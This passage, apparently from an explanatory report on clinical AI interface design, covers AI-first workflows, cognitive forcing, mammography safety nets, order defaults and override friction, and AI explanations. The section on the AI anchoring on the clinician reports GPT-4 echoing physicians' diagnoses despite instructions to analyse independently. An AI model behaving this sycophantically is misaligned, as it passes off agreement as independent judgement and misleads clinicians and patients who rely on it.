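Unlike Dratsch and colleagues, the researchers planted no wrong advice, so the trial measures physicians' overall performance and provides little evidence about whether they could resist an error. A physician who copied the AI's answers every time would have scored about 87%, more than either group did. The AI-first group may have done well on the final diagnosis because its members anchored on answers that were usually good. On a case the AI got wrong, the same anchoring would have pulled them towards the mistake. Everett and colleagues suspect that the AI is more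 persuasive when physicians see its answer before completing their own. The trial gives a hospital that wants the best average score from a strong AI some reason to show its answer first, but no reason to think that doing so preserves the physician's ability to override it.

### When the AI anchors on the clinician

During the sessions, the trial's facilitator noticed that the AI's supposedly independent analyses resembled what the physicians had just typed. The researchers then compared 29 cases from each group. In 48% of the AI-second cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses also appeared in the AI's list. The figure was 3% in the AI-first cases, which served as a baseline because the AI had not seen the physician's answers. The recommended next steps overlapped completely in 52% of AI-second cases and 24% of AI-first cases.

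The AI had been instructed to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's input. But the physician's answers were already in the text it was given, and they evidently still influenced it. Everett and colleagues link this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which researchers have traced partly to training that rewards the answers people prefer.

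So an AI's second opinion can be much less independent than it looks. If Dr Hale types "heart failure" and the AI's list includes heart failure, she can't tell whether the AI based that diagnosis on the same signs she did or repeated her suggestion. Bashkirova and Krpan's findings suggest that she would trust the AI more because it agreed with her. In the trial, 97% of the AI-second physicians said that seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses. Some of that increase may have come from the AI repeating what they had told it.

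The comparison covered only two of the six cases, and newer models may behave differently from GPT-4. With any model, though, a hospital could keep the doctor's answer from influencing the AI. The software could send the AI the case without that answer, save the result, and only then show the two side by side. Some of the physicians who broke the trial's rules did something similar when they pasted in the case without their own answers. The separation would be harder to maintain on a ward, because doctors' notes often name the suspected diagnosis and the AI may read those notes.

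### Cognitive forcing

Asking the clinician to answer first is one form of cognitive forcing. Doctors were using other forms before clinical AI, such as checklists, pauses before a final diagnosis, and explicitly ruling out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted cognitive forcing to AI advice and tested it on 199 people recruited online. They reasoned that people rarely examine each recommendation and instead decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of how good it is.

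For each picture of a meal, the participants had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which identified the wrong ingredient. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds while the screen displayed a message that the AI was processing the image.

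| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance, but people who used it still did far worse on the misleading questions than people with no AI. It reversed a little under half of the drop in performance caused by the wrong suggestions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that making people answer first works better than the other two.

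Across all the questions, forcing gave no advantage. The AI was wrong on a quarter of them, so the published averages imply that forcing lowered people's success rate on the rest from roughly 72% to 67%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise describes the designs as reducing reliance on both correct and incorrect advice. Forcing led people to override a larger share of both wrong and right recommendations. With a more accurate AI, the same changes in override rates would have lowered overall accuracy.

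Participants also rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex than those that simply explained the suggestion, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. They liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. Across the experiment, people who gave an interface higher ratings for trust and preference tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chose a design by asking its doctors which they preferred could easily pick the less safe one.

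Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Among people high in this trait, forcing raised the share of completely correct answers when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11%. A completely correct answer had both the right ingredient and the best replacement. Among people low in the trait, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. Both groups improved by about the same amount on the easier first choice, the ingredient.

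Vejandla and colleagues (*Scientific Reports*, 2026) later found no benefit in an experiment on medical decisions. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (*AI Watchdog*, 2026) found that AI recommendations biased the psychiatric violence-risk decisions of 373 participants, and that three forcing designs failed to reduce this bias, particularly among participants low in need for cognition.

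The difference may arise because forcing works only when thinking harder can reveal the error. Anyone who looks again at a plate of food can see the rice that the AI missed. But a recommendation that overstates a patient's risk of violence because of his race may look reasonable in his case, since the bias shows only across many cases.

Changing the form of the advice may help more in such decisions. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose between medical and police help for someone in a mental health crisis. Recommendations from a biased AI led both groups to choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, people's decisions remained as unbiased as they had been without AI. With the flag, they still had to decide for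 themselves what to do, and this required no extra step.

More recent experiments outside medicine also suggest that forcing does not work by demanding extra effort. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested warnings that appeared when a chatbot was steering users towards a particular choice. Plain warnings cut the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 72% to 54%. When people also had to type a response to the warning, the share was 63%, which was not reliably different from the share with plain warnings or with none. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

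Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking them to identify the assumptions behind a plan reduced overreliance most, without making the work feel more demanding. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, although participants found it more helpful. Asking both questions brought no further gain. Designers therefore have to find the right question for the task and can't assume that asking more questions is safer.

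### The PRAIM safety net

The fourth workflow, in which the AI responds only to a finished reading, was tested in ordinary practice in PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between 2021 and 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Radiologists could read each mammogram in their usual software or in a viewer with AI support from the company Vara.

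The viewer includes what the company calls a safety net. The radiologist first reads the mammogram without any marks from the AI. If she judges it normal and the AI rates it as highly suspicious, an alert opens and shows her the suspicious area. She then has to either accept the suggestion and change her reading or reject it.

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| At least one radiologist used the AI viewer | 260,739 |
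| AI score high enough to trigger the safety net | 3,959 |
| Alert appeared after a normal reading | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed the reading | 1,077 |
| Recall for further tests | 541 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 204 |

The alert appeared in only about one examination in 117, and radiologists changed their reading in 48% of those cases. By contrast, clinicians override roughly 80% of drug-interaction warnings. The company had tuned the safety net to avoid false alarms, and an alert that appears only after a disagreement gives the radiologist something specific to check. Radiologists evidently do check, since the median reading time was 99 seconds for safety-net examinations and 30 seconds for those that the AI had put in neither category.

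Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with about 15% of all women recalled in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second radiologist might in principle have caught some of them. Of the 204, 142 were invasive and 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that does not always become dangerous. Treating the harmless ones would be a drawback of the safety net, and the researchers do not yet know how many there were.

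The researchers also don't know what happened to the women in the 1,156 cases where the radiologist rejected the alert. Some rejections will have spared a healthy woman a recall, and others may have left a cancer undetected until it caused symptoms or showed up at the next screening. They plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up. PRAIM shows that radiologists will change a finished reading when the AI gives them good reason, but it doesn't yet show that they are good at telling correct alerts from incorrect ones.

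Detection was 17.6% higher in the AI group overall, at 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women against 5.7, with no increase in recalls. This difference cannot all be attributed to the safety net. Radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, so the researchers had to adjust for differences between the groups. The viewer also had an AI-first feature, which tagged 59% of the AI group's examinations as normal before anyone had read them.

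Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on the tagged examinations but still found 20 cancers in them, so they hadn't stopped looking. But the researchers acknowledge that such tags may exploit automation bias to reduce unnecessary recalls. The same bias could lead a radiologist to pass over a cancer, as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, where readers missed more of the cancers that the AI had missed. The safety net would not help in such cases, because it activates only for examinations that the AI rates as highly suspicious.

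Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection of breast cancer*, placed the AI later still. Two radiologists read each mammogram as usual, and the AI then acted as an additional reader that could send a case for further review. Eisemann and colleagues report that this also found extra cancers, most of them aggressive. The radiologists didn't have to reverse their own recorded answers, because disagreements went to a separate review.

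Screening suits these designs because a mammogram reading has a clear end, and a woman can safely wait for a second look. Dr Hale's assessment has no clear end because her opinion of the patient develops over several visits and a series of orders. If she has missed a case of sepsis, an AI that waits for her to finish may warn her too late.

### How users get round the sequence

A workflow that requires clinicians to think first works only if they do so, and even in studies clinicians have found ways to avoid it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, six physicians departed from the instructions, all of them in the AI-second group, and they made up one in seven of that group. They were paid for an hour's work, had a facilitator on hand and were told to put quality ahead of quantity, whereas a doctor with patients waiting has more reason to skip a step.

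Clinicians can also enter a first answer without making a judgment. In the interface that Fogliato and colleagues used, all 33 findings were set to "no" by default, and one click revealed the AI's answers. Nothing suggests that the veterinary radiologists abused this, but a hurried user could have recorded a complete set of provisional answers without looking at the X-ray. A hospital that required a first answer from Dr Hale might collect many entries reading "unwell, ?cause". Delays are no harder to get around, since a user who has to wait 30 seconds for advice can spend that time on another task.

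Experiments may understate the problem because researchers remove careless participants. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing to remove ingredients that weren't on the plate. That is reasonable in a study of how people think about advice, but a hospital can't exclude staff who click through without paying attention.

In PRAIM, some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the examinations tagged as normal and then switched to their old software for the rest, so the safety net could not alert them on the cases most likely to contain cancer. They switched because, for much of the study, the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images of a patient at once, and its annotations did not display properly in consensus conferences when colleagues had used different software.

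## Default actions and friction

Inconveniences as small as those of the PRAIM viewer can determine whether clinicians follow a recommendation. The screen's designer controls which choices are inconvenient by setting the default action and how much friction each choice involves.

### Why defaults work

People may keep a default because changing it takes effort, they haven't noticed it, or they take it as advice from whoever set it up. Dr Hale might leave the fluid order ticked because she is tired, has only skimmed the list, or assumes the hospital's sepsis specialists had a reason for ticking it.

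*The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support* (Pontefract, Coleman and colleagues, 2018) reports direct evidence of inattention from focus groups with 16 pharmacists and 11 physicians at two English hospitals. When a doctor picked a drug, the prescribing software could propose the rest of the order, including a standard dose. Doctors sometimes accepted doses they had not intended, and pharmacists then had to get them corrected. One physician guessed that 30% to 40% of pharmacists' messages concerned doses that differed from the standard one. The problem was worst on admission wards, where doctors record what patients already take and a patient's existing dose may differ from the standard one.

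The same discussions suggest that a default dose nobody chose can later be mistaken for a colleague's deliberate decision. Physicians covering wards at night said they tended to leave another team's prescriptions alone, since there might be a good reason for an odd dose. One described finding an apparent error and wondering whether a colleague had intended it or the software had filled it in.

Wang and Groene (2020), in *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, reviewed 17 studies and found that changing defaults consistently changed what physicians did. Only three of the studies gave a theory of why their intervention should work, so designers often have to guess the reason, and the right remedy depends on it. Removing a click helps a tired doctor but not one who never saw the option. A doctor who mistakes a default for expert advice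 would benefit more from a note explaining who set it and for which patients.

### Four designs for the same order

A designer who wants to offer Dr Hale two litres of fluid can set up the order in at least four ways.

| Design | If she does nothing | To accept | To override |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-selection | No fluid | Tick the fluid and sign | Leave it unticked |
| Pre-ticked order | No fluid until she signs the set of orders | Sign the set | Untick the fluid, then sign |
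| Order placed unless cancelled | The fluid goes ahead | Nothing | Find the order and cancel it in time |
| Forced choice | The screen stays open | Click "accept" | Click "reject" |

When a system recommends giving a fluid, an order box left empty by default favours withholding it, though it may look neutral. A good recommendation can then fail because nobody got round to it. Ticking the box in advance favours giving the fluid. Some alerts also set a default for an order the clinician has already written. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied warnings about painkillers that a patient's genes make riskier. The default in these alerts is to remove the painkiller, and the alert offers another in its place.

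When software places a recommended order unless the doctor cancels it, no response counts as consent, even if the doctor never saw the message. Requiring the doctor to accept or reject the recommendation avoids this problem, and either answer takes the same effort. But it also delays doctors who have no view yet, and a doctor who gets the prompt twenty times a night may start clicking the same button every time.

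### What acute-care clinicians preferred

In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to compare two of these designs. They surveyed 57 people working mainly in intensive care and emergency medicine at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. They also interviewed 11: six nurses, three physicians and two advanced practice providers, a group that includes nurse practitioners. The interviewees saw mock-ups of an AI alert recommending that a patient with an infection receive a balanced fluid, such as lactated Ringer's, instead of the normal saline the clinician had ordered.

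One mock-up had buttons marked "accept" and "reject". The other showed a message that the software had already ordered lactated Ringer's instead, and the clinician had to cancel that order to undo the change. Ten of the 11 preferred the buttons.

Their main reason was that they wanted to keep control. One nurse liked having time to review which fluid was better for the patient, and a nurse practitioner said that people should be able to override a tool meant to support them. An emergency physician described the right attitude as "trust, but verify". The survey results fit this preference. Three-quarters of respondents would trust AI advice about a stable ward patient, but only 44% would trust it about a critically ill one, for whom an automatic change of fluid would be most worrying.

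The interviewees also disliked extra work, and one nurse warned that people would avoid a tool that made them click more. Yet the interviewees chose buttons over automatic substitution, which takes no clicks to accept. They were apparently willing to click if it let them make the decision themselves.

The interviewees gave opinions on mock-ups and might behave differently with a patient in front of them. The two versions differed in wording, everyone saw the pairs of mock-ups in the same order, and several of the researchers were running a trial of the real alert. Over half of the interviewees were nurses, whom the researchers left out of a later exercise on treatment decisions because those decisions might fall outside a nurse's role. Darla and colleagues warn of a "preference-effectiveness paradox", in which clinicians may prefer optional alerts and then miss them.

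### What doctors did with pre-ticked orders

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports how doctors responded to pre-ticked orders in an alert that ran for a year across 15 primary care clinics. The alert appeared when a doctor opened the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure. A blood-pressure drug and a blood test were already ticked, and the doctor could also request an electronic consultation with a kidney specialist. To close the alert, the doctor had to accept it, defer it or give a reason for overriding it.

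| Path | Steps | Result, out of 1,243 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Click "accept", then sign the orders in a separate shopping cart | Blood test placed in the cart after 28.2%, signed after about 9% |
| Override | Click "do not order", then choose a reason from a list | 59.6% |
| Defer | Click "do not order", then choose "remind me next visit" | 14.6% |

Each path took about two steps, although declining the drug and the test separately would add a click to the second and third paths. The pre-ticked boxes made accepting easier on the first screen, but the shopping cart then reversed the default, because an order does nothing until somebody signs it. Doctors left most orders unsigned in the cart. They signed 33% to 39% of orders for the two main types of new drug, 12% to 14% of orders to raise the dose of the same types, and none of the orders for consultations.

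The alert still changed treatment. Of the patients whose doctors saw it, 49.9% were treated in line with its advice, compared with 34.6% of those whose doctors did not see it. Some doctors who closed the alert or left its orders unsigned probably ordered the treatment later in their usual way, so counting only what they did inside the alert would understate its influence.

Doctors could defer without giving a reason, and the researchers suspect that some did so to avoid the list of reasons. In 18 of the 182 deferrals, the doctor deferred again at the next visit. Some answers to the list were unhelpful, including a free-text comment that was just the letter "x". Another doctor pointed out that they had never met the patient. The alert required a decision when the chart opened, which added friction for some doctors before they could have formed a view.

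Pre-ticking probably caused some mistakes too. The researchers found four drug orders that doctors appeared to have signed in error, and a patient pointed out each one. One patient noticed losartan, a blood-pressure drug, on a visit summary and wrote that they had never taken it. The doctor replied that it looked like a misunderstanding and removed the order.

### Trials of defaults and active choice

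The largest effect comes from an order that went ahead unless somebody cancelled it. In *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) studied 562 people with advanced cancer at 15 clinics in Tennessee. An algorithm identified patients who might benefit from palliative care, which treats symptoms and distress alongside the cancer treatment. At seven randomly chosen clinics, the clinician received a message saying that a referral would go ahead unless they replied within 48 hours to stop it. The message asked for a reason if they did. Otherwise, a nurse called the patient to offer an appointment.

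At clinics where palliative care referral was the default, 43.9% of patients had seen a specialist within 12 weeks, compared with 8.3% at the other clinics. Clinicians opted out for only 31 of the 296 patients, most often because they thought the symptoms were not severe enough. The results don't show how often clinicians who did not opt out agreed with the referral and how often they never read the message. Patients could also decline, and more than a third of those the nurse was able to offer an appointment did not agree to one.

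The default saved a click, and the nurse also took over explaining the referral and booking it. Among patients who died, 6.5% in the default group had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 16.1% in the other group. Quality of life did not improve measurably, although about half of the patients surveyed had dropped out by the end.

In active choice, the software asks the clinician to decide and pre-selects neither answer. Wang and Groene describe several tests of it at the University of Pennsylvania. In one randomised trial, 32 primary care physicians received a list of patients eligible for a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, and had to say whether they would prescribe it for each patient and why. Prescribing rose by 4.1 percentage points more than under usual care, but the difference was not statistically significant. Another 32 physicians were also told how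 their prescribing compared with their colleagues'. Their prescribing rose by 5.8 points more than under usual care, a statistically significant difference.

Orders for preventive care rose more at clinics with prompts to "accept" or "cancel" an order than at clinics without them. The difference was 11.8 percentage points for colonoscopies, 12.4 for mammograms and 6.6 for flu vaccines. These comparisons were not randomised.

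These figures do not establish that a default is several times as powerful as a forced choice, because the tasks were different and nobody telephoned the statin patients to arrange their prescriptions. All of these studies also measured success by how often clinicians followed the guideline, so they show how to raise acceptance of advice already known to be good for most patients. None of them measured whether clinicians still caught the cases where that advice was wrong.

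### Friction on overriding and friction on accepting

A designer who adds a step to accepting or overriding a recommendation has to decide whether to protect the software's advice or the clinician's own assessment. Friction on overriding protects the advice, because some clinicians who would have rejected it will not bother. Cognitive forcing puts the friction on accepting instead, which protects independent judgement because clinicians can't simply agree and move on.

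A trial by Meeker and colleagues (2016) made it harder for primary care doctors to go against prescribing advice. Prompts required them to justify in writing any antibiotic they prescribed for a respiratory infection that didn't call for one, but they didn't have to explain a decision not to prescribe. When the prompts ended, these doctors were prescribing antibiotics inappropriately at 6.1% of such visits, compared with 14% at control clinics, according to Medical Xpress (2017).

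A year later, the rate of unwise antibiotic prescriptions had risen to 10.2% among the doctors who no longer had to justify them, while at the control clinics it had fallen to 12%. The gap had shrunk from about eight percentage points to two. If the prompt had taught doctors when antibiotics work, its effect should have lasted longer. It more likely worked by making an unwise prescription tiresome or embarrassing to write. It is hard to say whether the effort or the embarrassment mattered more, because doctors had to type an explanation that colleagues could read.

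In a smaller pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, Persell and colleagues tested similar prompts on 28 clinicians and found no detectable effect from requiring a written justification. All the clinicians had first completed a training module, and inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across the whole group. This left little room for the prompt to reduce it further, and the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect.

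### The block on warfarin

Strom and colleagues (2010) made overriding much harder. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, can cause bleeding when a patient also takes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. At two Philadelphia hospitals, pharmacists already telephoned doctors who ordered the two together, but some doctors kept doing so. The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to either the existing telephone calls or a nearly absolute block on ordering the two drugs together (Strom and Schinnar 2011, in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*).

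The block stopped the order and described the combination as "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. A clinician could override it by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a type of pneumonia. Clinicians entered that reason only seven times.

In the blocked group, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of the alerts, compared with 13.5% in the other group. The ethics board had been so sure the block would work that it questioned whether it was acceptable to withhold it from half of the clinicians. The trial was stopped early, after about six months, because the block had delayed or prevented treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient who was supposed to receive it preventively never did. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day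 and the other for three days.

The researchers found no infections or clots caused by the delays. They had not established how many patients bled after taking both drugs, so they could not say whether the block had prevented more harm than it risked. The trial does show that a strong block can fail in both directions at once, since clinicians still reordered the drug after 43% of the alerts while a few patients who needed treatment went without. The block became less effective after the first three months, perhaps because clinicians had learned how to get round it.

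### Tests with AI

Meeker, Strom and their colleagues tested alerts that followed fixed rules, and the algorithm in the palliative care trial was a score based on national guidelines. AI adds at least one difficulty, because a doctor who can check whether a patient takes warfarin may have no way to check why a model has put him in a high-risk group.

The fluid alert behind the Emory mock-ups is now in a live trial called PRECISE. A machine-learning algorithm uses five vital signs to sort patients with suspected infection into four groups (Morrison, Overley and colleagues, 2026, *Development to implementation to evaluation*). In earlier analyses, one group had a lower death rate with balanced fluids. If a clinician orders saline for a patient in that group, the alert may open and offer a choice of balanced fluids. The clinician can keep the saline but has to give a reason.

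The live alert therefore matches neither mock-up. Unlike the disliked version, it does not change the order automatically, but it makes refusing harder than accepting. By the time of the report, it had opened 1,378 times across six hospitals, and clinicians had cancelled or dismissed 26.3% of the alerts, far below the usual rate for drug-interaction warnings. The rate may be low partly because clinicians must give a reason for refusing, and partly because the alert is rare, appears while they are ordering the fluid and has the alternative ready.

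Testing before the launch showed why clinicians need a way to refuse the software's recommendations. In four of the first 25 test cases, the software filled in missing vital signs as zeros and classified the patients anyway. The team fixed this, but the software would not flag a wrong number, such as a mistyped blood pressure. The clinician at the bedside is most likely to know that the number is wrong. In an emergency, she can also bypass the alert by ordering fluid aloud.

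The trial protocol, *The Precision Resuscitation With Crystalloids in Sepsis (PRECISE) Trial*, describes a comparison of 30-day mortality between patients whose clinicians can receive the alert and patients whose clinicians cannot. This will show whether the alert saves lives, but not what requiring a reason contributes, because every alert includes that requirement.

An earlier trial of machine learning used a weaker default. *Patient Identification for Serious Illness Conversations* describes how Manz and colleagues (2020) used a model to estimate which cancer patients were likely to die within six months. Clinicians were shown up to six of the highest-risk patients due for a visit the following week, and by default received text messages prompting them to talk with these patients about their wishes. Parikh and colleagues report that this reduced the use of cancer drugs at the end of life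 by 2.9 percentage points, compared with 9.6 in their own trial. The effect may have been smaller because clinicians who received a text still had to start a difficult conversation, whereas ignoring the referral message in the later trial in effect made the referral.

None of these trials varied the effort needed to override the same AI recommendation, and none included deliberately wrong recommendations to see which clinicians would catch them. Until a trial does both, the case for or against friction in AI systems will rest largely on its effects in rule-based systems.

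### Counting the effort

A hospital can at least measure how long each choice takes on its own screens. For Dr Hale's fluid, suppose each click takes two seconds, and reading the menu, typing and entering a password take somewhat longer.

| Step | Clicks | Seconds | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accept:** sign the set of orders | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Override:** untick the fluid | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Open the menu of reasons, read it and choose "other" | 2 | 10 | 1 |
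| Type "heart failure" | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Enter a password and confirm | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Sign the remaining orders | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total for overriding** | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| **Total if a consultant must approve by telephone** | 5 | 265 | 2 |

Twenty-five seconds is not much for one patient, but the delay recurs every time the model is wrong. If 22 of Dr Hale's next 25 alerts are false, as the Epic sepsis model's record would suggest, and she withholds the fluid each time, overriding will take her about nine minutes. Signing for the fluid on all 25 alerts would take 50 seconds. With the telephone calls, overriding will take her 97 minutes, and the consultant will be on the phone for 88 of them.

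The number of people an override involves probably matters more than the number of clicks. A clinician who needs a second person has to wait and may face an awkward conversation in the middle of the night. A hospital that shortened the override menu but still required a phone call would remove very little of the friction.

If the fluid instead has its own line with two buttons, "give" and "withhold", and neither is pre-selected, each choice takes two clicks, including the signature, and about four seconds. The hospital could offer "heart failure" as an optional one-click reason and still learn something from the answers.

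Even if accepting and overriding the recommendation took the same number of clicks, the screen would still favour the AI, because agreeing with it saves Dr Hale the work of forming her own view. She can accept the recommendation without leaving her chair, but she has to examine the patient before she can responsibly withhold the fluid, and that might take ten minutes.

### When effort should be unequal

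Adding friction to overrides makes sense when they do more harm than good, which the accuracy condition can roughly indicate. Suppose an extra step deters half of all overrides, right and wrong alike. In the earlier example, overriding the 97% accurate AI added a net 10 or so errors per 1,000 recommendations, and the extra step would reduce that to about 5. The more careful clinicians removed a net 14 errors per 1,000 by overriding the 90% accurate AI, and with the extra step they would remove only 7.

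Friction that deters good and bad overrides equally only reduces the overall effect of overriding, whether helpful or harmful. It could be more useful if it mainly deterred doctors who were unsure and had reason to be. But a long menu also deters doctors who are sure but busy, and the otoendoscopy study gives little reason to think that clinicians know when they are right.

Some mistakes are much easier to undo than others, so accuracy is not the only consideration. If Dr Hale wrongly withholds the fluid, she can start it half an hour later, with some harm to a patient who needed it. But she can't easily remove two litres of fluid given by mistake to a man whose heart is failing. That is a reason to ask for an extra confirmation before the fluid runs, whether the AI or the doctor proposed it. Adding friction to the dangerous action is usually safer than adding it to disagreement with the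 AI.

Overriding the software is sometimes the dangerous choice. The teenager who received a 38-fold overdose would have been better off if the warning had been very hard to dismiss. Such an obstacle is reasonable when the warning is seldom wrong, the possible harm is severe and the patient can safely wait a short time. The warfarin block met only some of these conditions. Its designers foresaw one legitimate exception and provided a quick way to proceed in that case, but a clinician with any other good reason had to telephone. A safer version would let a clinician who declares an emergency proceed at once and have a pharmacist follow up afterwards.

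Requiring equal effort to accept or refuse a recommendation is the better choice when neither option is clearly more dangerous and nobody has shown that the AI outperforms the staff. The choice between saline and balanced fluids fits this description fairly well. The PRECISE protocol notes that more than a dozen trials, with over 35,000 critically ill patients, have found no consistent difference in survival, and the trial has yet to establish whether the algorithm can identify patients who do benefit. Asking clinicians for a reason to keep saline is defensible during the trial, because the trial needs the two groups to receive different fluids. A hospital that copied the alert before the results came out would have less justification for making refusal harder.

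Dr Hale's set of orders could mix the designs. Blood cultures do little harm and could stay ticked. So could the antibiotics, subject to the usual allergy checks, because a delay can be fatal in sepsis and a single unnecessary dose is usually the smaller risk. The fluid would start unticked, with a question beside it about signs of heart failure. For most patients the question would take the doctor a couple of seconds to answer, and for this one it would prompt her to consider heart failure before anyone hung the bag.

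## Explanations, confidence signals and withheld advice

A question about heart failure helps Dr Hale only because somebody foresaw that exception and put it on the screen. Designers can't foresee every way a model will go wrong, so they also look for more general ways to help clinicians spot bad advice. They can explain the advice, show how likely it is to be right, or hide it when it looks doubtful.

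### What an explanation has to do

Suppose the sepsis banner listed low blood pressure, a fast pulse and raised lactate as the reasons for its warning. The warning would sound sensible because Dr Hale's patient has all three, but heart failure can also cause them, so she would see the same reasons whether the model was right or wrong. Now suppose the banner showed that the model had used only those three measurements and had no access to his heart scans or his doctors' notes. That message is less impressive, but she would know within seconds to check the scans and notes.

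An explanation helps a doctor disagree with an AI recommendation if it makes mistakes easier to find. One that only makes the advice more persuasive hinders disagreement, because it gives a busy doctor a reason not to check.

A useful explanation should tend to be less convincing when the advice is wrong. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time. If doctors find 90% of its explanations convincing whether or not the advice is right, a convincing explanation leaves the chance that the advice is right at 90%. If they find 90% of the explanations convincing when the advice is right but only 30% when it is wrong, a convincing explanation raises that chance to about 96%. An unconvincing one lowers it to about 56%, which is a good reason to re-examine the patient.

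Researchers have measured whether explanations increase clinicians' trust more often than whether they improve safety. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 33 studies that had measured trust, 24 of which reported that explanations increased it. More trust is good for patients only when the AI's advice is reliable. Only six studies had measured safety, of which two found an improvement and two found harm. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies and found two that showed explanations to the people using the AI, and none that tested whether the explanations changed their decisions.

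### Heat maps, similar cases and written rationales

A heat map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the AI's answer. It can expose a crude mistake, for instance if the brightest area is a ruler lying beside the mole. If the brightest area is the mole, the doctor learns that the model relied on the mole but not which of its features mattered. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, another review, warns that some of these maps change substantially after tiny changes to the image, and that others highlight broad regions instead of precise structures.

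A second kind of display shows earlier images that resemble the patient's. Comparing them takes the doctor more effort than reading a sentence, but it uses a skill she already has. But if the software shows only images with the diagnosis it has predicted, a harmless mole that it has mistaken for cancer will appear beside similar-looking cancers. The doctor would be better able to spot the mistake if she also saw similar-looking harmless moles.

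Written rationales come from a language model, which sometimes is given another model's diagnosis and writes the reasons for it. It can then produce plausible reasons for a wrong diagnosis as easily as for a right one. Even when a single model does both jobs, its explanation may not reflect how it reached the diagnosis.

### Lay people in the dermatology study

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared these three kinds of explanation with a prediction accompanied only by the model's confidence. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 with the same main figures. The researchers recruited 623 people without medical training and 153 primary care physicians. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the four displays and to seeing the AI's answer either before or after giving their own.

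The lay people looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. People's accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it.

| Display | Change when the AI was right (points) | Change when the AI was wrong (points) | Overall change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
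| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every explanation increased both the gain from good advice and the loss from bad advice, and written rationales increased them most. When the AI was wrong, the loss was larger with written rationales than with the prediction alone, and this difference was statistically significant. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays.

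The quality of the written rationales seemed to matter little. Three dermatologists rated the explanations. When the AI was right but its explanation was rated poor, lay people did better with a written rationale than with a heat map or a set of similar cases. They apparently responded more to the rationale's fluency than to its content. When the AI was wrong, the rationales also made people's confidence a worse guide to whether their own answers were right.

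The rationales rarely included signs that weren't in the photograph. In one case the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma. The rationale correctly described the mole's two halves as not matching, but a lay person had no way of knowing that harmless moles can look like that too. Dr Hale would have the same problem with a banner that listed the low blood pressure, fast pulse and raised lactate.

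Compared with the bare prediction, a written rationale raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. The rationale therefore raises average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, so a company that tested only overall accuracy would tend to choose the display that made errors hardest to catch.

The rationales came from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model now several generations old, and the study's prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. A current model would probably describe a mole more accurately but might also write more persuasively, so it is hard to say whether lay people would do better or worse with it.

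### Physicians in the same study

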